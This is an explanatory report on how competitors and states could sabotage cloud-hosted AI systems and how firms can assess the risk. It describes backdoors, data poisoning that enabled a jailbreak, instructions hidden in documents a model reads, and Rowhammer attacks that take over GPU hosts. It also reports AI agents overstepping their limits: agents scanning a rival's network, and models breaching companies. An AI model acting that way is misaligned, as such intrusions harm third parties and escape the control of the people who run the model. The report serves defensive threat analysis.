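# Sabotage of cloud-hosted AI systems by competitors: how it is done, and how firms assess and limit the risk

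## Cloud-hosted AI and what sabotage of it means

Cloud-hosted AI runs on somebody else's computers. A firm sends text, images or other data over a network to a model that another organisation operates, and gets an answer back. Sabotage is deliberate interference that makes the system worse, biased or unavailable. A competitor, whether a firm or a state, has a motive for this. Cloud hosting also creates opportunities for sabotage, because several outside organisations handle the question or the answer along the way.

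The model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), a working draft dated 26 July, gives the standard account of how they are produced. In training, developers start with weights that are often random, feed the model an enormous quantity of text, and adjust the weights step by step as it learns to predict the next word. A second, much smaller round on chosen examples, called fine-tuning, turns the result into something useful, such as a chatbot or a reader of technical documents. Some developers publish their weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run the model, while others keep them secret and sell access. In July 2026 Rescorla judged that all of the most capable models had secret weights, which partly explains why firms accept a dependence they might otherwise avoid.

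In an invented example, a manufacturer of aircraft parts uses a hosted model to read the written report from each part's first inspection and decide whether a person should check the part a second time. A rival bids for the same contracts. If the model wrongly clears a part, a cracked bracket may end up on an aircraft, which could lead to a recall and a lost customer or, at worst, a failure in flight. If the model wrongly flags sound parts, inspectors waste their days and deliveries slip. If the model gives no answer, parts pile up, or somebody under pressure ships them unchecked. Any of these failures would benefit the rival, which could cause them without going near the factory.

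### One inspection report, there and back

The request begins on the manufacturer's computers. Its software adds instructions to the inspection report that tell the model what to look for and how to answer. The software may also find and send relevant documents, such as earlier reports on the same part or a metal supplier's data sheet. This step, called retrieval, lets the model use facts that were not in its training data. The manufacturer controls the software and the instructions, but not all of the retrieved documents, because outsiders wrote some of them.

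Next the request may pass through a router, a service that forwards requests to one or more model suppliers and returns the answers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the attractions for software developers: one address for many models, less trouble with access keys, lower cost, and a fallback when a supplier fails. But a router also adds another party between the manufacturer and the supplier. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the manufacturer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which picks one of its own accounts with a supplier, attaches that account's credentials and opens a second encrypted connection. Even if both connections are secure, the router holds the whole exchange in readable form between them, and whoever operates it could rewrite the answer on its way back.

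The request then arrives at an endpoint, the network address at which a supplier serves a given model. The supplier's software typically adds standing instructions, applies filters against misuse and chooses which group of machines will process the request. The supplier may not be the model's developer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the company serves its Claude models directly and also through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, on three makes of chip. Two customers who request the same model can therefore depend on different companies and hardware.

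The endpoint runs on a physical machine, which is often rented. Several customers, called tenants, may share it. The operator who owns the machine controls the building, the power and the hardware, and can be a competitor of the firm whose model runs there. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that SpaceX would give Anthropic the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX also owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic turns to Elon Musk-owned SpaceX for AI compute as Claude demand surges*, Musk warned that he would remove Anthropic or other clients from the data centres if their AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and called this a new form of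 supply chain risk. In November, Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, put this business at more than half of SpaceX's income. None of this is evidence that SpaceX has tampered with anything, but it shows that an AI developer's rival can own the machine on which the developer's customers depend, and that those customers may have had no say in the arrangement.

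The model on that machine turns the report into an answer, which goes back through the supplier and the router to the manufacturer's software. The software then sends the part either to a second inspector or to dispatch. The manufacturer controls only the two ends of this route, and everything in between belongs to others.

### Stealing a model, spoiling it, turning it

Information security aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has made unauthorised changes, and availability means that the system is in service when someone needs it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of a threat to each: stealing a model's weights, planting a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger), and flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

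Theft gets much of the attention, but it differs from sabotage. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original running as before, so the parts manufacturer would still get the same answers. Some theft does not need a break-in. A rival developer can put questions to a model in bulk and train its own model on the replies, which is known as distillation. Rescorla relays Anthropic's report of over 3 million such exchanges by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Distillation harms the developer whose work is copied. Theft matters to the customer mainly as preparation for sabotage, because an attacker with a copy of the model, or a similar one, can practise attacks at leisure. Rescorla notes that inputs designed to fool one image classifier will often fool another.

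Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two aims of attacks on integrity. "Model sabotage" makes a model less intelligent or less efficient, while "model subversion" makes it serve the attacker's interests. Both are sabotage in everyday language, so "degradation" is a clearer name for the first. A degraded model at the parts manufacturer would misread reports of every kind. A subverted one might read nearly all of them correctly but clear cracked parts from a single production line, or clear any part whose report contains a certain harmless-looking phrase.

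Subversion ranges from constant biases to secret loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne consider a constant bias fairly easy to find, because an evaluator who asks enough questions on the affected subject will see it. A backdoor can stay inactive through every test that lacks its trigger. A model with secret loyalties schemes for the attacker across many situations without any trigger, though they think current models lack the abilities for this.

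They also regard degradation as relatively easy to detect through benchmarks and performance monitoring. That is plausible for large losses of quality, but Anthropic's experience in 2025 gives reason to doubt it for small ones. Three bugs, none involving an attacker, intermittently degraded Claude's answers during August and early September. The first appeared on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the same bug affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic concedes that its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A saboteur who caused only a modest loss of quality could presumably have gone undetected for some time too, and a customer would have had far less to investigate with than Anthropic,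 which had full access to its own systems.

Banerjee and Aarne are chiefly concerned with poisoned training data, which an attacker plants to make the trained model misbehave. Customers of hosted AI also have to consider the parties between them and the model, who can degrade or subvert the service without changing the model's weights. A supplier can degrade it by secretly answering with a cheaper model. To subvert it, Rescorla observes, a provider could quite easily detect particular cases and handle them separately, so that the model gives false answers in those cases and keeps its general quality elsewhere. The manufacturer's hosted model could then pass every routine test and still approve brackets it should reject.

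### Why the customer cannot simply check

If a cracked bracket does get through and the manufacturer wants to know whether somebody interfered, it has little to go on beyond the report and the answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of suppliers that covertly swap one model for another, describes this as an information asymmetry, because the supplier can see the weights and the machines but the customer cannot. A router makes this worse because, as Xie and colleagues point out, software on the customer's side cannot tell whether the router returned the supplier's exact response or a substitute.

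The manufacturer could send the same report again and compare the answers, but it couldn't be very confident in the comparison, because answers vary by chance. A language model writes in small units called tokens, roughly words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Customers can often turn off this randomness by setting a control called temperature to zero, which makes the model take the likeliest token every time. In theory, identical requests then get identical answers. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines tested this by sending an open model 1,000 identical requests, at temperature zero, to say something about the physicist Richard Feynman. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers. The answers matched for the first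 102 tokens, then differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The order of the sums inside a model depends on how many requests the machine is processing together, and so on how busy other customers are. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the chips can have the same effect. Modified arithmetic can fix this, but it slows the model down. Thinking Machines used it to get 1,000 identical answers,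 but in a separate speed test its improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Only the machine's operator can make this change. Without it, an unchanged model may label the same borderline inspection report "check again" on Monday and "clear" on Tuesday.

Statistical tests can allow for chance, but legitimate changes are harder to handle because suppliers often alter their systems. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that a public model name refers to a whole stack: weights, standing instructions, retrieval, misuse filters, settings, hardware and serving software. Suppliers revise these for maintenance, safety or capacity, or to try a new version on some users, often under the same name. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become oddly flattering. OpenAI blamed a training update and reversed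 it within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. An endpoint can also serve the right model in an unfamiliar way, a complication that *API-TAIL* (2026) includes in its test for swapped models.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from OpenAI between March and May 2026 to see how often the configuration behind a fixed model name changes. They used six model names, including four dated versions that customers widely treat as frozen, and kept the prompt, account and settings the same. Each response carried an identifier that OpenAI describes as marking the configuration behind it. The steadiest name, a dated one, returned 37 different identifiers in two months, and the least steady returned 223. This shows that a dated name does not guarantee a fixed configuration. It does not show that 223 different models were used, because OpenAI has not published exactly what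 the identifier means, and a change of server software might be enough to alter it. If the manufacturer finds that its model behaves differently this month, it cannot tell from the difference alone whether the cause was an upgrade or an attack.

### Bringing the model in-house

Rescorla concludes that using a hosted model means trusting its provider to look after the data and return proper answers. The provider can change the model's behaviour at will, even for particular users, so other customers' good experience gives the manufacturer only limited reassurance.

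The manufacturer could instead download an open model and run it on its own machines. This removes the router, the supplier's endpoint and the rented hardware from the path, and it lets the manufacturer keep using the same copy it tested. Rescorla agrees that this reduces the risk but does not think it eliminates it, because somebody else still trained the model and a buyer cannot detect malicious intent by inspecting the weights. A malicious developer might build a model that behaves well under test and badly in production. This is even easier if the model consults outside material while it works, such as the metal supplier's data sheet, since that material could contain the trigger. Rescorla also says the best open models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, and a less capable model may miss more cracks even if nobody has sabotaged it.

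## Working out who could interfere and who has

The aircraft-parts manufacturer needs to list who could interfere with its model, whether it keeps the hosted one or moves to an open one. It can start by following an inspection report along its route and naming the organisation at each stop: the publishers of any retrieved documents, the router, the supplier, and the other tenants of the machine. These all have some access already. The list should also include parties that would like the manufacturer's checks to go wrong but have no access yet, because a rival can hack, bribe or buy its way in. For each party, the manufacturer should work out what the party could change, what access that would take, what the party would gain, and whether anybody at the factory would notice.

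| Party | What it could change | Access it needs | What it gains | Would the manufacturer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firm | Documents the model reads; whether the service stays up; the answers, if it gets inside a supplier | None for public documents; otherwise a break-in, a bribed employee or a stake in a supplier | Contracts that the manufacturer loses | An outage at once; a few wrongly cleared parts perhaps only after a failure |
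| Rival state | Anything on the route, including the data that trains the model | A break-in, a recruited employee or legal power over a supplier | A weaker aircraft industry, or unreliable aircraft, in the other country | Probably not, if it picks its targets narrowly |
| Supplier's employee | Weights, standing instructions or serving software, depending on the job | The employee already has it | Revenge, a bribe or the success of a cause | Only if answers get worse across the board |
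| Fellow tenant | Nothing, unless it escapes its own compartment; then files, keys and perhaps software | An account with the same operator, and a flaw in the machine's partitions | Usually money from stolen keys | Perhaps through an odd bill; the escape itself is invisible from outside |
| Router operator | The report, the instructions, the choice of model and the answer | The operator already has it | Savings from a cheaper model, or payment from a rival | Hardly ever from the answers alone |
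| Publisher of documents the model reads | Facts in those documents, or instructions hidden in them | None beyond publishing or sending a document | A sale, or a pass for its own material | Yes, if a person reads the document closely |
| The supplier itself | Everything, for all customers or for one | The supplier already has it | Lower costs, leverage in a dispute, or an advantage if it also competes | A withdrawal at once; a quiet change with difficulty |

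The parties with the most to gain from interfering are mostly not the ones with the most access. The rival bidder wants the contracts but has no access to the system, while the router operator could rewrite every answer but has no particular stake in the bracket market. The manufacturer should therefore look hardest at how one party could acquire both motive and access. The rival might pay one of the supplier's employees or buy the router company. The supplier might start making aircraft parts or merge with a company that does. Business ties can change quickly. Anthropic, for example, began renting machines from the owner of xAI. A list of who could interfere may therefore be out of date within months.

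It is much harder to say how likely each party is to act. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI systems, because they have the budgets, the skills and a history of similar operations. They rank insiders next, as "moderately likely". The threat of prosecution deters insiders, but they have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access, and about the junior engineers who handle training data and weights every day without attracting much attention.

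This ranking covers the most advanced models and the American government's use of them, so the manufacturer can't simply copy it. A state that would risk a diplomatic crisis to disable an enemy's drones has less reason to take that risk over brackets, unless the brackets go into the enemy's aircraft. For most manufacturers, I expect the ranking to depend more on who already has access. The known incidents are a partial check on that guess.

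### The intern at ByteDance

The clearest insider case is from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* draws on an internal company memo and the website of China's national prosecutors. According to the memo, an intern who was unhappy with how the company allocated resources deliberately tampered with code in June and July 2024, significantly disrupting the training of a research team's model. ByteDance ended his internship in August and told his school. It later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that lawsuits between Chinese companies and their employees are common, but that a claim this large against an intern is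 unusual.

This account comes entirely from ByteDance, and a court's decision to hear the claim does not make it true. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. Online rumours put the losses at tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called a gross exaggeration. The company maintains, according to TechNode (2024), that the tampering did not affect its official projects or other business. Stressing the harm would help ByteDance seek damages, but playing it down would help it keep customers.

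According to ByteDance, a junior person with ordinary access and a common workplace grievance spoiled a model's training over several weeks. Anyone who considered only profit when filling in the "gain" column would have left him out. The case involved neither a competitor nor a hosted model in use by customers, but it is still useful to the manufacturer because a supplier's staff may include people with similar grievances and access to the live service, whom the manufacturer will never meet.

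### Railway's agents at Primcloud

In November 2026 the founder of Primcloud, a cloud platform, publicly accused an engineer at Railway, a competitor, of trying to hack Primcloud. Waqas (2026), in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*, reported that the engineer admitted testing AI agents on Primcloud. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision.) According to the founder, the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned the company's network. Primcloud lost no data.

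The engineer denied any bad intent. According to Inc. Russia, he said he was testing whether agents could create accounts on other companies' platforms, and stopped the program when it got out of control. Railway's chief executive apologised and banned staff from testing AI on outside organisations without manual control. He later said that the engineer had built a tool for finding security flaws in his own time, using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that the engineer had run it once and stopped it within 15 minutes. Primcloud's founder replied that his company had never invited outsiders to look for flaws, and that its terms treat any scan as a security violation.

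The two explanations from Railway's side are not entirely consistent. One describes a program that opens accounts and the other a program that hunts for security flaws, and a hunt for flaws makes the search for secrets look less like an accident. But an engineer who wanted to hurt a competitor would probably not choose a method that could be easily traced to him. By these accounts, a competitor's employee did intrude, but calling it sabotage is hard to justify because nothing shows that Railway ordered the intrusion or that anyone tried to alter Primcloud's service.

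It does show that such an attempt now takes little effort. One person built the tool in his spare time, and 15 minutes were enough to start a public row between two companies. The "access it needs" entry for a rival firm used to imply a team of skilled hackers or a well-placed accomplice, but that assumption is becoming less reliable.

It also suggests a party missing from the table, an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. Banerjee and Aarne include AI systems with goals of their own among their main threats, though they think current models probably lack the ability to corrupt other models. However, The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that Anthropic's models had breached three companies since April 2026, and that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a security test after an outside evaluator mistakenly gave it internet access. The manufacturer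 could likewise be harmed without having an enemy, if an agent broke into its router or supplier for reasons unrelated to aircraft parts.

### A break-out from a shared machine

Railway, which runs other firms' software, was itself attacked two weeks before the row with Primcloud. The attack shows how a fellow tenant can become dangerous. The manufacturer might use a platform like Railway to run the program that sends its inspection reports to the model. It would then store on that platform the secret key that identifies it to the model's supplier.

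Before such a program can run, the platform has to build it, which means turning the customer's code into something a machine can execute. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that Railway ran several customers' builds on the same virtual machine and relied on software to keep them apart. At 07:28 on 20 October an attacker used a previously unknown flaw to get partly out of one build and read some of the files on the machine underneath. These included a credential that Railway's build servers use to identify themselves to its other systems. Railway had meant the credential only for build work, but an internal scheduling system accepted it for more than that and let the attacker read the records of other builds.

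From there, the attacker could soon reach the records of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's source code, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The attacker used the code to find a misconfigured permission, which led to a machine that could decrypt customers' stored settings. The attacker took settings from up to 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total, and tokens for the linked accounts of 1,852 users. Railway's first alert came six and a half hours after the break-out, and it took about another 19 hours to get the attacker out.

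Railway believes that the attacker wanted keys to AI services, to sell to people who would use them for distillation. Its database logs support the claim that the attacker wanted keys, because the attacker searched for settings whose names matched such keys. This was theft, and nobody has claimed that the attacker altered a customer's model. But the same access would have been useful to a saboteur. With the manufacturer's key, a rival could use up its spending limit, so that the supplier refused the real inspection reports. Some of the linked accounts were on GitHub, where many firms keep their code. Depending on its permissions, a token for one of these accounts might let a rival change the manufacturer's own software, which would be worse than anything it could do with a key.

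The defence also interrupted part of the service for customers. Railway stopped all builds twice, the second time at 07:22 on 21 October, and did not restore them for every type of customer until 22:49 the next day. A firm that needed to correct its software during those 39 hours may have had to wait.

### Whether sabotage pays

The attackers at Railway stole things instead of breaking them, as Banerjee and Aarne would expect. They do not count cybercriminals among the main threats to the integrity of AI, because tampering with a model earns far less than stealing its weights, stealing data or holding a firm's files to ransom, and takes too much skill to be worth a criminal's time.

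Events in the autumn of 2026 mostly support this. By November, according to iTnews, 15 AI platforms had disclosed security incidents, and much of what is known about them concerns stolen access. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, watched attackers use two stolen keys to make about 2.5 million requests to Amazon's AI service, which probably cost more than $100,000. Google's investigators found victims with fraudulent charges of up to $1 million. At Railway, unauthorised use cost an estimated $740,000. Criminals who can make this much money from stolen access have little reason to learn how to corrupt a model.

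Banerjee and Aarne offer a counterexample to their own argument. If investment funds relied on language models for economic analysis, an attacker could poison a model's training data so that it overrates a certain company, buy the shares before the funds do, and sell once the funds have pushed up the price. They doubt that this would be worth the trouble when there are easier financial crimes. The attacker cannot predict how much the model will influence actual trades, has to time the purchase around a training process that somebody else controls, and risks attracting regulators who look for unusual trading.

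I think they are right about criminals, but the argument doesn't transfer to competitors. A criminal has to turn a corrupted model into money somehow, whereas a rival bidder gets paid through its normal business when the manufacturer loses a contract. For the rival, the sum looks roughly like this:

expected gain = (increase in the chance of winning × profit on the contract) − cost of the attack − (chance of getting caught × loss if caught)

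Whether a rival would gain from sabotage depends on the method, as some invented figures show. Suppose the contract is worth $20 million in profit and sabotage would raise the rival's chance of winning it by five percentage points, which is worth $1 million. A break-in at the supplier might cost $500,000 and carry a 5% chance of discovery. If discovery led to $50 million in court losses and lost business, that risk would cost $2.5 million on average, and the rival would expect to lose $2 million overall. With a method that costs $5,000 and has a 1% chance of discovery, it would expect to gain about $495,000. The calculation leaves out that most managers would never consider either method. Banerjee and Aarne's argument rests on high skill and high cost, but the example shows that these are features of particular methods.

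Several methods are cheap and need no break-in. Banerjee and Aarne point out that anyone can try to poison the public data that developers use to train their models. In 2025 a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code collections, and DeepSeek's R1 model picked it up in training, which let users get around its safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that attackers could prompt a model to give bad answers and then rate them highly, hoping that the developer will train on the ratings. Neither method looks very attractive for the rival bidder. It could not be sure that the developer would use its material, it might wait months for the next training run, and it would damage a model that its own staff may use unless it chose a trigger specific to the manufacturer.

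Documents suit this kind of interference better. A rival that publishes a technical note, or a metal supplier that sends a data sheet, can get text to the manufacturer's model within days, and some firms already plant instructions for AI assistants in their web pages. The method is cheap and targets a particular use, and if challenged, the publisher can say that the text was ordinary marketing.

A supplier or router operator can also profit from tampering without any hostile intent. It can charge for a good model, secretly answer with a cheaper one, and keep the difference on each request. Banerjee and Aarne don't discuss such substitution in this connection because they concentrate on changes to the model itself. The effect on the manufacturer's inspections could be much the same as that of a deliberate attack, and the party responsible would not need to know that the reports were about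 aircraft.

### When the rival is a state

States might sabotage AI for reasons that have nothing to do with the customers who rely on it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it produce an AI powerful enough to dominate them. They might begin by covertly interfering with the model's training, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The three men call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the threat could keep every side from making a reckless bid for dominance.

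Banerjee and Aarne are more sceptical. They consider state sabotage of AI unlikely at current levels of ability, arguing that the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and that weapons development does not yet depend on it. They note that states have tended to sabotage military technology and critical infrastructure, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme and the Triton malware attacked industrial safety systems. Even states with the means to sabotage AI have reasons to hold back. A state that gets caught faces diplomatic consequences and retaliation, and an unknown software flaw used on a minor target may be unavailable for a major one. Banerjee and Aarne expect sabotage to become more likely as AI becomes more important to weapons, and their premises could quickly become outdated.

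Another difficulty with the theory of mutual sabotage is that a state has to know how close its rival is to a decisive training run. If it can't tell that run from a routine one, it may attack too early or fail to attack in time. Covert sabotage makes this worse, because a developer may blame a failed training run on an ordinary bug, and a threat that the other side hasn't noticed will not deter it.

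A maker of aircraft parts is probably more at risk from an attack aimed at someone else than from one aimed at it. If a state degraded a leading developer's models or knocked out a data centre, every customer of that developer would suffer, whatever its business. A manufacturer with military contracts must consider being targeted directly as well. Its own government, or the supplier's, could also interfere. The Pentagon has raised a similar concern as a customer, that Anthropic might alter or disable a model the Pentagon relied on.

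### Why so few cases come to light

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of a firm secretly altering a rival's hosted model. There are good reasons why such cases would rarely become public even if they happened, so the lack of confirmed cases does not show that the risk is small, though it may be.

A victim has to notice sabotage before investigating it, and sabotage is harder to notice than theft. When a key is stolen, the customer sees the charges on a bill. When a model has been made slightly too lenient with cracked brackets, the customer may see no sign of it, or may find a cracked bracket months later with no obvious link to the model. Railway caught its intruder because the stolen credential was making unusual requests to an internal system. That method would miss an employee or router operator who misused ordinary access, because they would make no unusual requests.

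A victim or supplier that notices sabotage may prefer to keep quiet. Laws that require disclosure mostly cover leaks of personal data or serious disruption to important services, and a run of doubtful answers about metal parts may count as neither. Disclosure can also be late or incomplete. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but, according to Chen, did not explain publicly until October, after rumours had begun to circulate on Chinese social media. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also breached a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, found that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named Modal Labs in its account.

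Finally, investigators have to establish who did it and why. At Railway they had detailed logs but still could not tell whether the attacker ran the services that resold the stolen keys. In the Primcloud case the engineer admitted his involvement after the founder publicly accused him, but his intention was in dispute. The main American statute on computer intrusion requires proof of intent, and The Indian Express cites law firms as saying that no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI program rather than a human causes the intrusion. A competitor could therefore use an agent and claim the damage was an accident. A defendant might also try to blame the model's developer, although Inc. Russia says courts are losing patience with the excuse that AI is unpredictable.

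These losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that victims notice a third of cases, identify the culprit in a third of those, and go public with a third of the ones they solve. The public would then hear of one case in 27. If 20 firms had tampered with a rival's hosted model, there would be a 47% chance that none of the cases had become public. The calculation doesn't show that any firm has done this, and the true number could be zero. But the manufacturer should not rule out the router operator or the rival bidder merely because it can't find a case of one being caught.

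## Choosing and checking the machines the model runs on

A fellow tenant, an employee of the cloud operator or a hacker inside the data centre could reach the manufacturer's model through the machine it runs on, without touching the file that holds the weights. Before the model can answer anything, the machine copies the weights from that file into working memory, and it may then use the same copy for days. The developer can sign the file so that the operator can confirm nobody has altered it, but the signature does not cover the copy in memory. If somebody changes that copy, the model behaves differently while the file still passes every check.

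### What one wrong bit does

Memory holds each weight as a string of bits, ones and zeros. One common format uses 16 of them: one for the sign, five for an exponent that sets the rough size of the number, and ten for a fraction that sets its exact value. For nearly all numbers the rule is:

weight = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of 0. If the top bit of the exponent flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. If the lowest bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005, a change that probably nobody will notice.

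A model multiplies weights by other numbers and adds up the products. A product that is 65,536 times too large outweighs the rest of its sum, and the later stages of the model then use the wrong total. Some operators store weights in eight bits or fewer to save memory. If those bits hold a whole number within a fixed range, flipping one of them can't change the weight that much.

Bits sometimes flip by accident, but an attacker can also flip them deliberately. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row over and over so quickly that charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits change. The program needs permission to read only its own rows, and the rows next to them may belong to somebody else. For about a decade, Rowhammer was mainly a problem for the memory of ordinary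 processors. Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have their own memory.

### Three attacks from Toronto

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first attack to flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia GPU. The researchers used an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud operators rent out. Their program had only an ordinary user's permissions, but on a card whose users take turns, it could alter another user's data. They used it to damage image-recognition models, whose accuracy fell from 80% to less than 1% (The Hacker News, 2025).

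If this happened to the manufacturer's model, somebody would probably notice within a morning, because almost every answer would be wrong. The attack also produced only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte of memory, so an attacker needed some luck to flip a bit that mattered.

In April 2026 a larger Toronto team attacked the tables that a GPU uses to track which memory belongs to which program. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that corrupting these tables let an ordinary program read and write anywhere in the card's memory. The team then exploited flaws in Nvidia's driver to take full control of the host, the computer that contains the card. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* adds that the researchers could extract a language model's weights under certain conditions.

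Two other teams published similar takeovers at about the same time, but theirs worked only with the IOMMU switched off, which Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes as the default setting. The IOMMU limits which areas of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on. The Toronto team had reported its attack to Nvidia in November 2025 and later warned the big cloud companies. According to CyberInsider, Google paid a bounty for the finding.

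A saboteur would gain much more from controlling the host than from randomly damaging the model's weights. Anyone who controls the host can replace the model, edit its standing instructions or rewrite the answers to selected inspection reports.

### What error correction repairs and what it misses

The simple remedy for both Toronto attacks was to switch on error correction, which Nvidia had recommended in July 2025. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips with error correction built into the memory turn it on automatically. On older cards, someone has to check the setting.

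Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data. A toy version would store every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, giving 0001, the nearest valid entry is still 0000, and the machine restores it. If two bits flip, 0011 is equally close to both valid entries, so the machine detects the error but can't correct it. If three flip, 0111 is closer to 1111, so the machine changes it to 1111 and continues with the wrong value.

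Real memory uses a code that needs fewer check bits but has much the same limits. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred that Nvidia's workstation cards keep 8 check bits for every 128 bits of data. The cards correct one flipped bit in such a block and detect two. When the researchers flipped three bits in a block, the card flipped a fourth and logged a successful correction.

In GPUThor, published in August 2026, the team tried to produce enough bit flips for several to land in the same block. With error correction off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards of Nvidia's Ampere generation, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Across the four cards, 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three. The A5000 had 306 of the blocks with two flips and both of the blocks with three.

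The team could repeat its GPUThor test with error correction on for only one of the four cards, the A6000, which it owned. It rented the other three from a cloud provider that had left error correction off and gave customers no way to turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack took over the host from all four cards despite error correction, but the experiment supports this only for the A6000. The provider's customers were also exposed to earlier, weaker attacks that error correction would have stopped.

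On the protected A6000, hammering four sections of memory for about a day each produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one silent error. A detected error stops every program on the card, which then needs a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that a machine under attack would be out of service 23% of the time, assuming one such error an hour and about 18 minutes for each recovery. The manufacturer's inspections would be delayed, but someone would at least know that something was wrong.

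The silent error was more dangerous because the researchers could use it to take control of the host even with the IOMMU on. They also took over the host using detected errors, since the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after finding one, but this required the IOMMU to be off. Finding suitable memory cells took four days, and the takeover itself took minutes.

A long run of crashes might give such an attacker away, but the team could also search for usable cells without causing crashes. A sudden rise in corrected errors is another warning sign. However, the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent error does not trigger the mechanism that retires faulty rows of memory.

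### Which chips, and which customers

The attack caused no flips in Lin and colleagues' tests of the A10, L4, L40 and A30, all Nvidia data-centre chips. Nvidia says tested devices with HBM2e, a stacked memory found in larger data-centre chips such as the A100, showed none either, according to CyberInsider (2026). The published tests did not cover the H100 or the newer Blackwell chips.

The researchers can't yet tell why they saw no flips. These chips may be immune, or they may have different defences that a different pattern of reads could defeat. The A100's error correction is no stronger than the A6000's, so it could also mistake three flips for one, but nobody has shown how to cause three flips on the A100. For now, a data-centre chip is the safer choice, though it may still be vulnerable.

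In its updated advice, Nvidia recommends data-centre products where operators need more assurance, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for American researchers. Nvidia also tells operators to combine error correction with the IOMMU, verify that both work, watch for errors and unexpected resets, and review how customers share cards. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem. Lin and colleagues want stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is read, but manufacturers would have to build these defences into future hardware.

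The researchers planned to release their attack code on 15 November 2026. Its release on that date is unconfirmed, but an operator should assume that attackers have the code, since the paper describes the method in detail.

Rowhammer threatens the manufacturer only if an attacker can run their own program on the GPU that hosts its model. Other customers of the same endpoint usually can't, because they just send text for the supplier's software to process. The danger arises when the supplier rents part of a card and another tenant runs programs on the rest. It can also arise on an unshared card if the supplier lets an AI agent run code there or installs a software package that somebody has tampered with.

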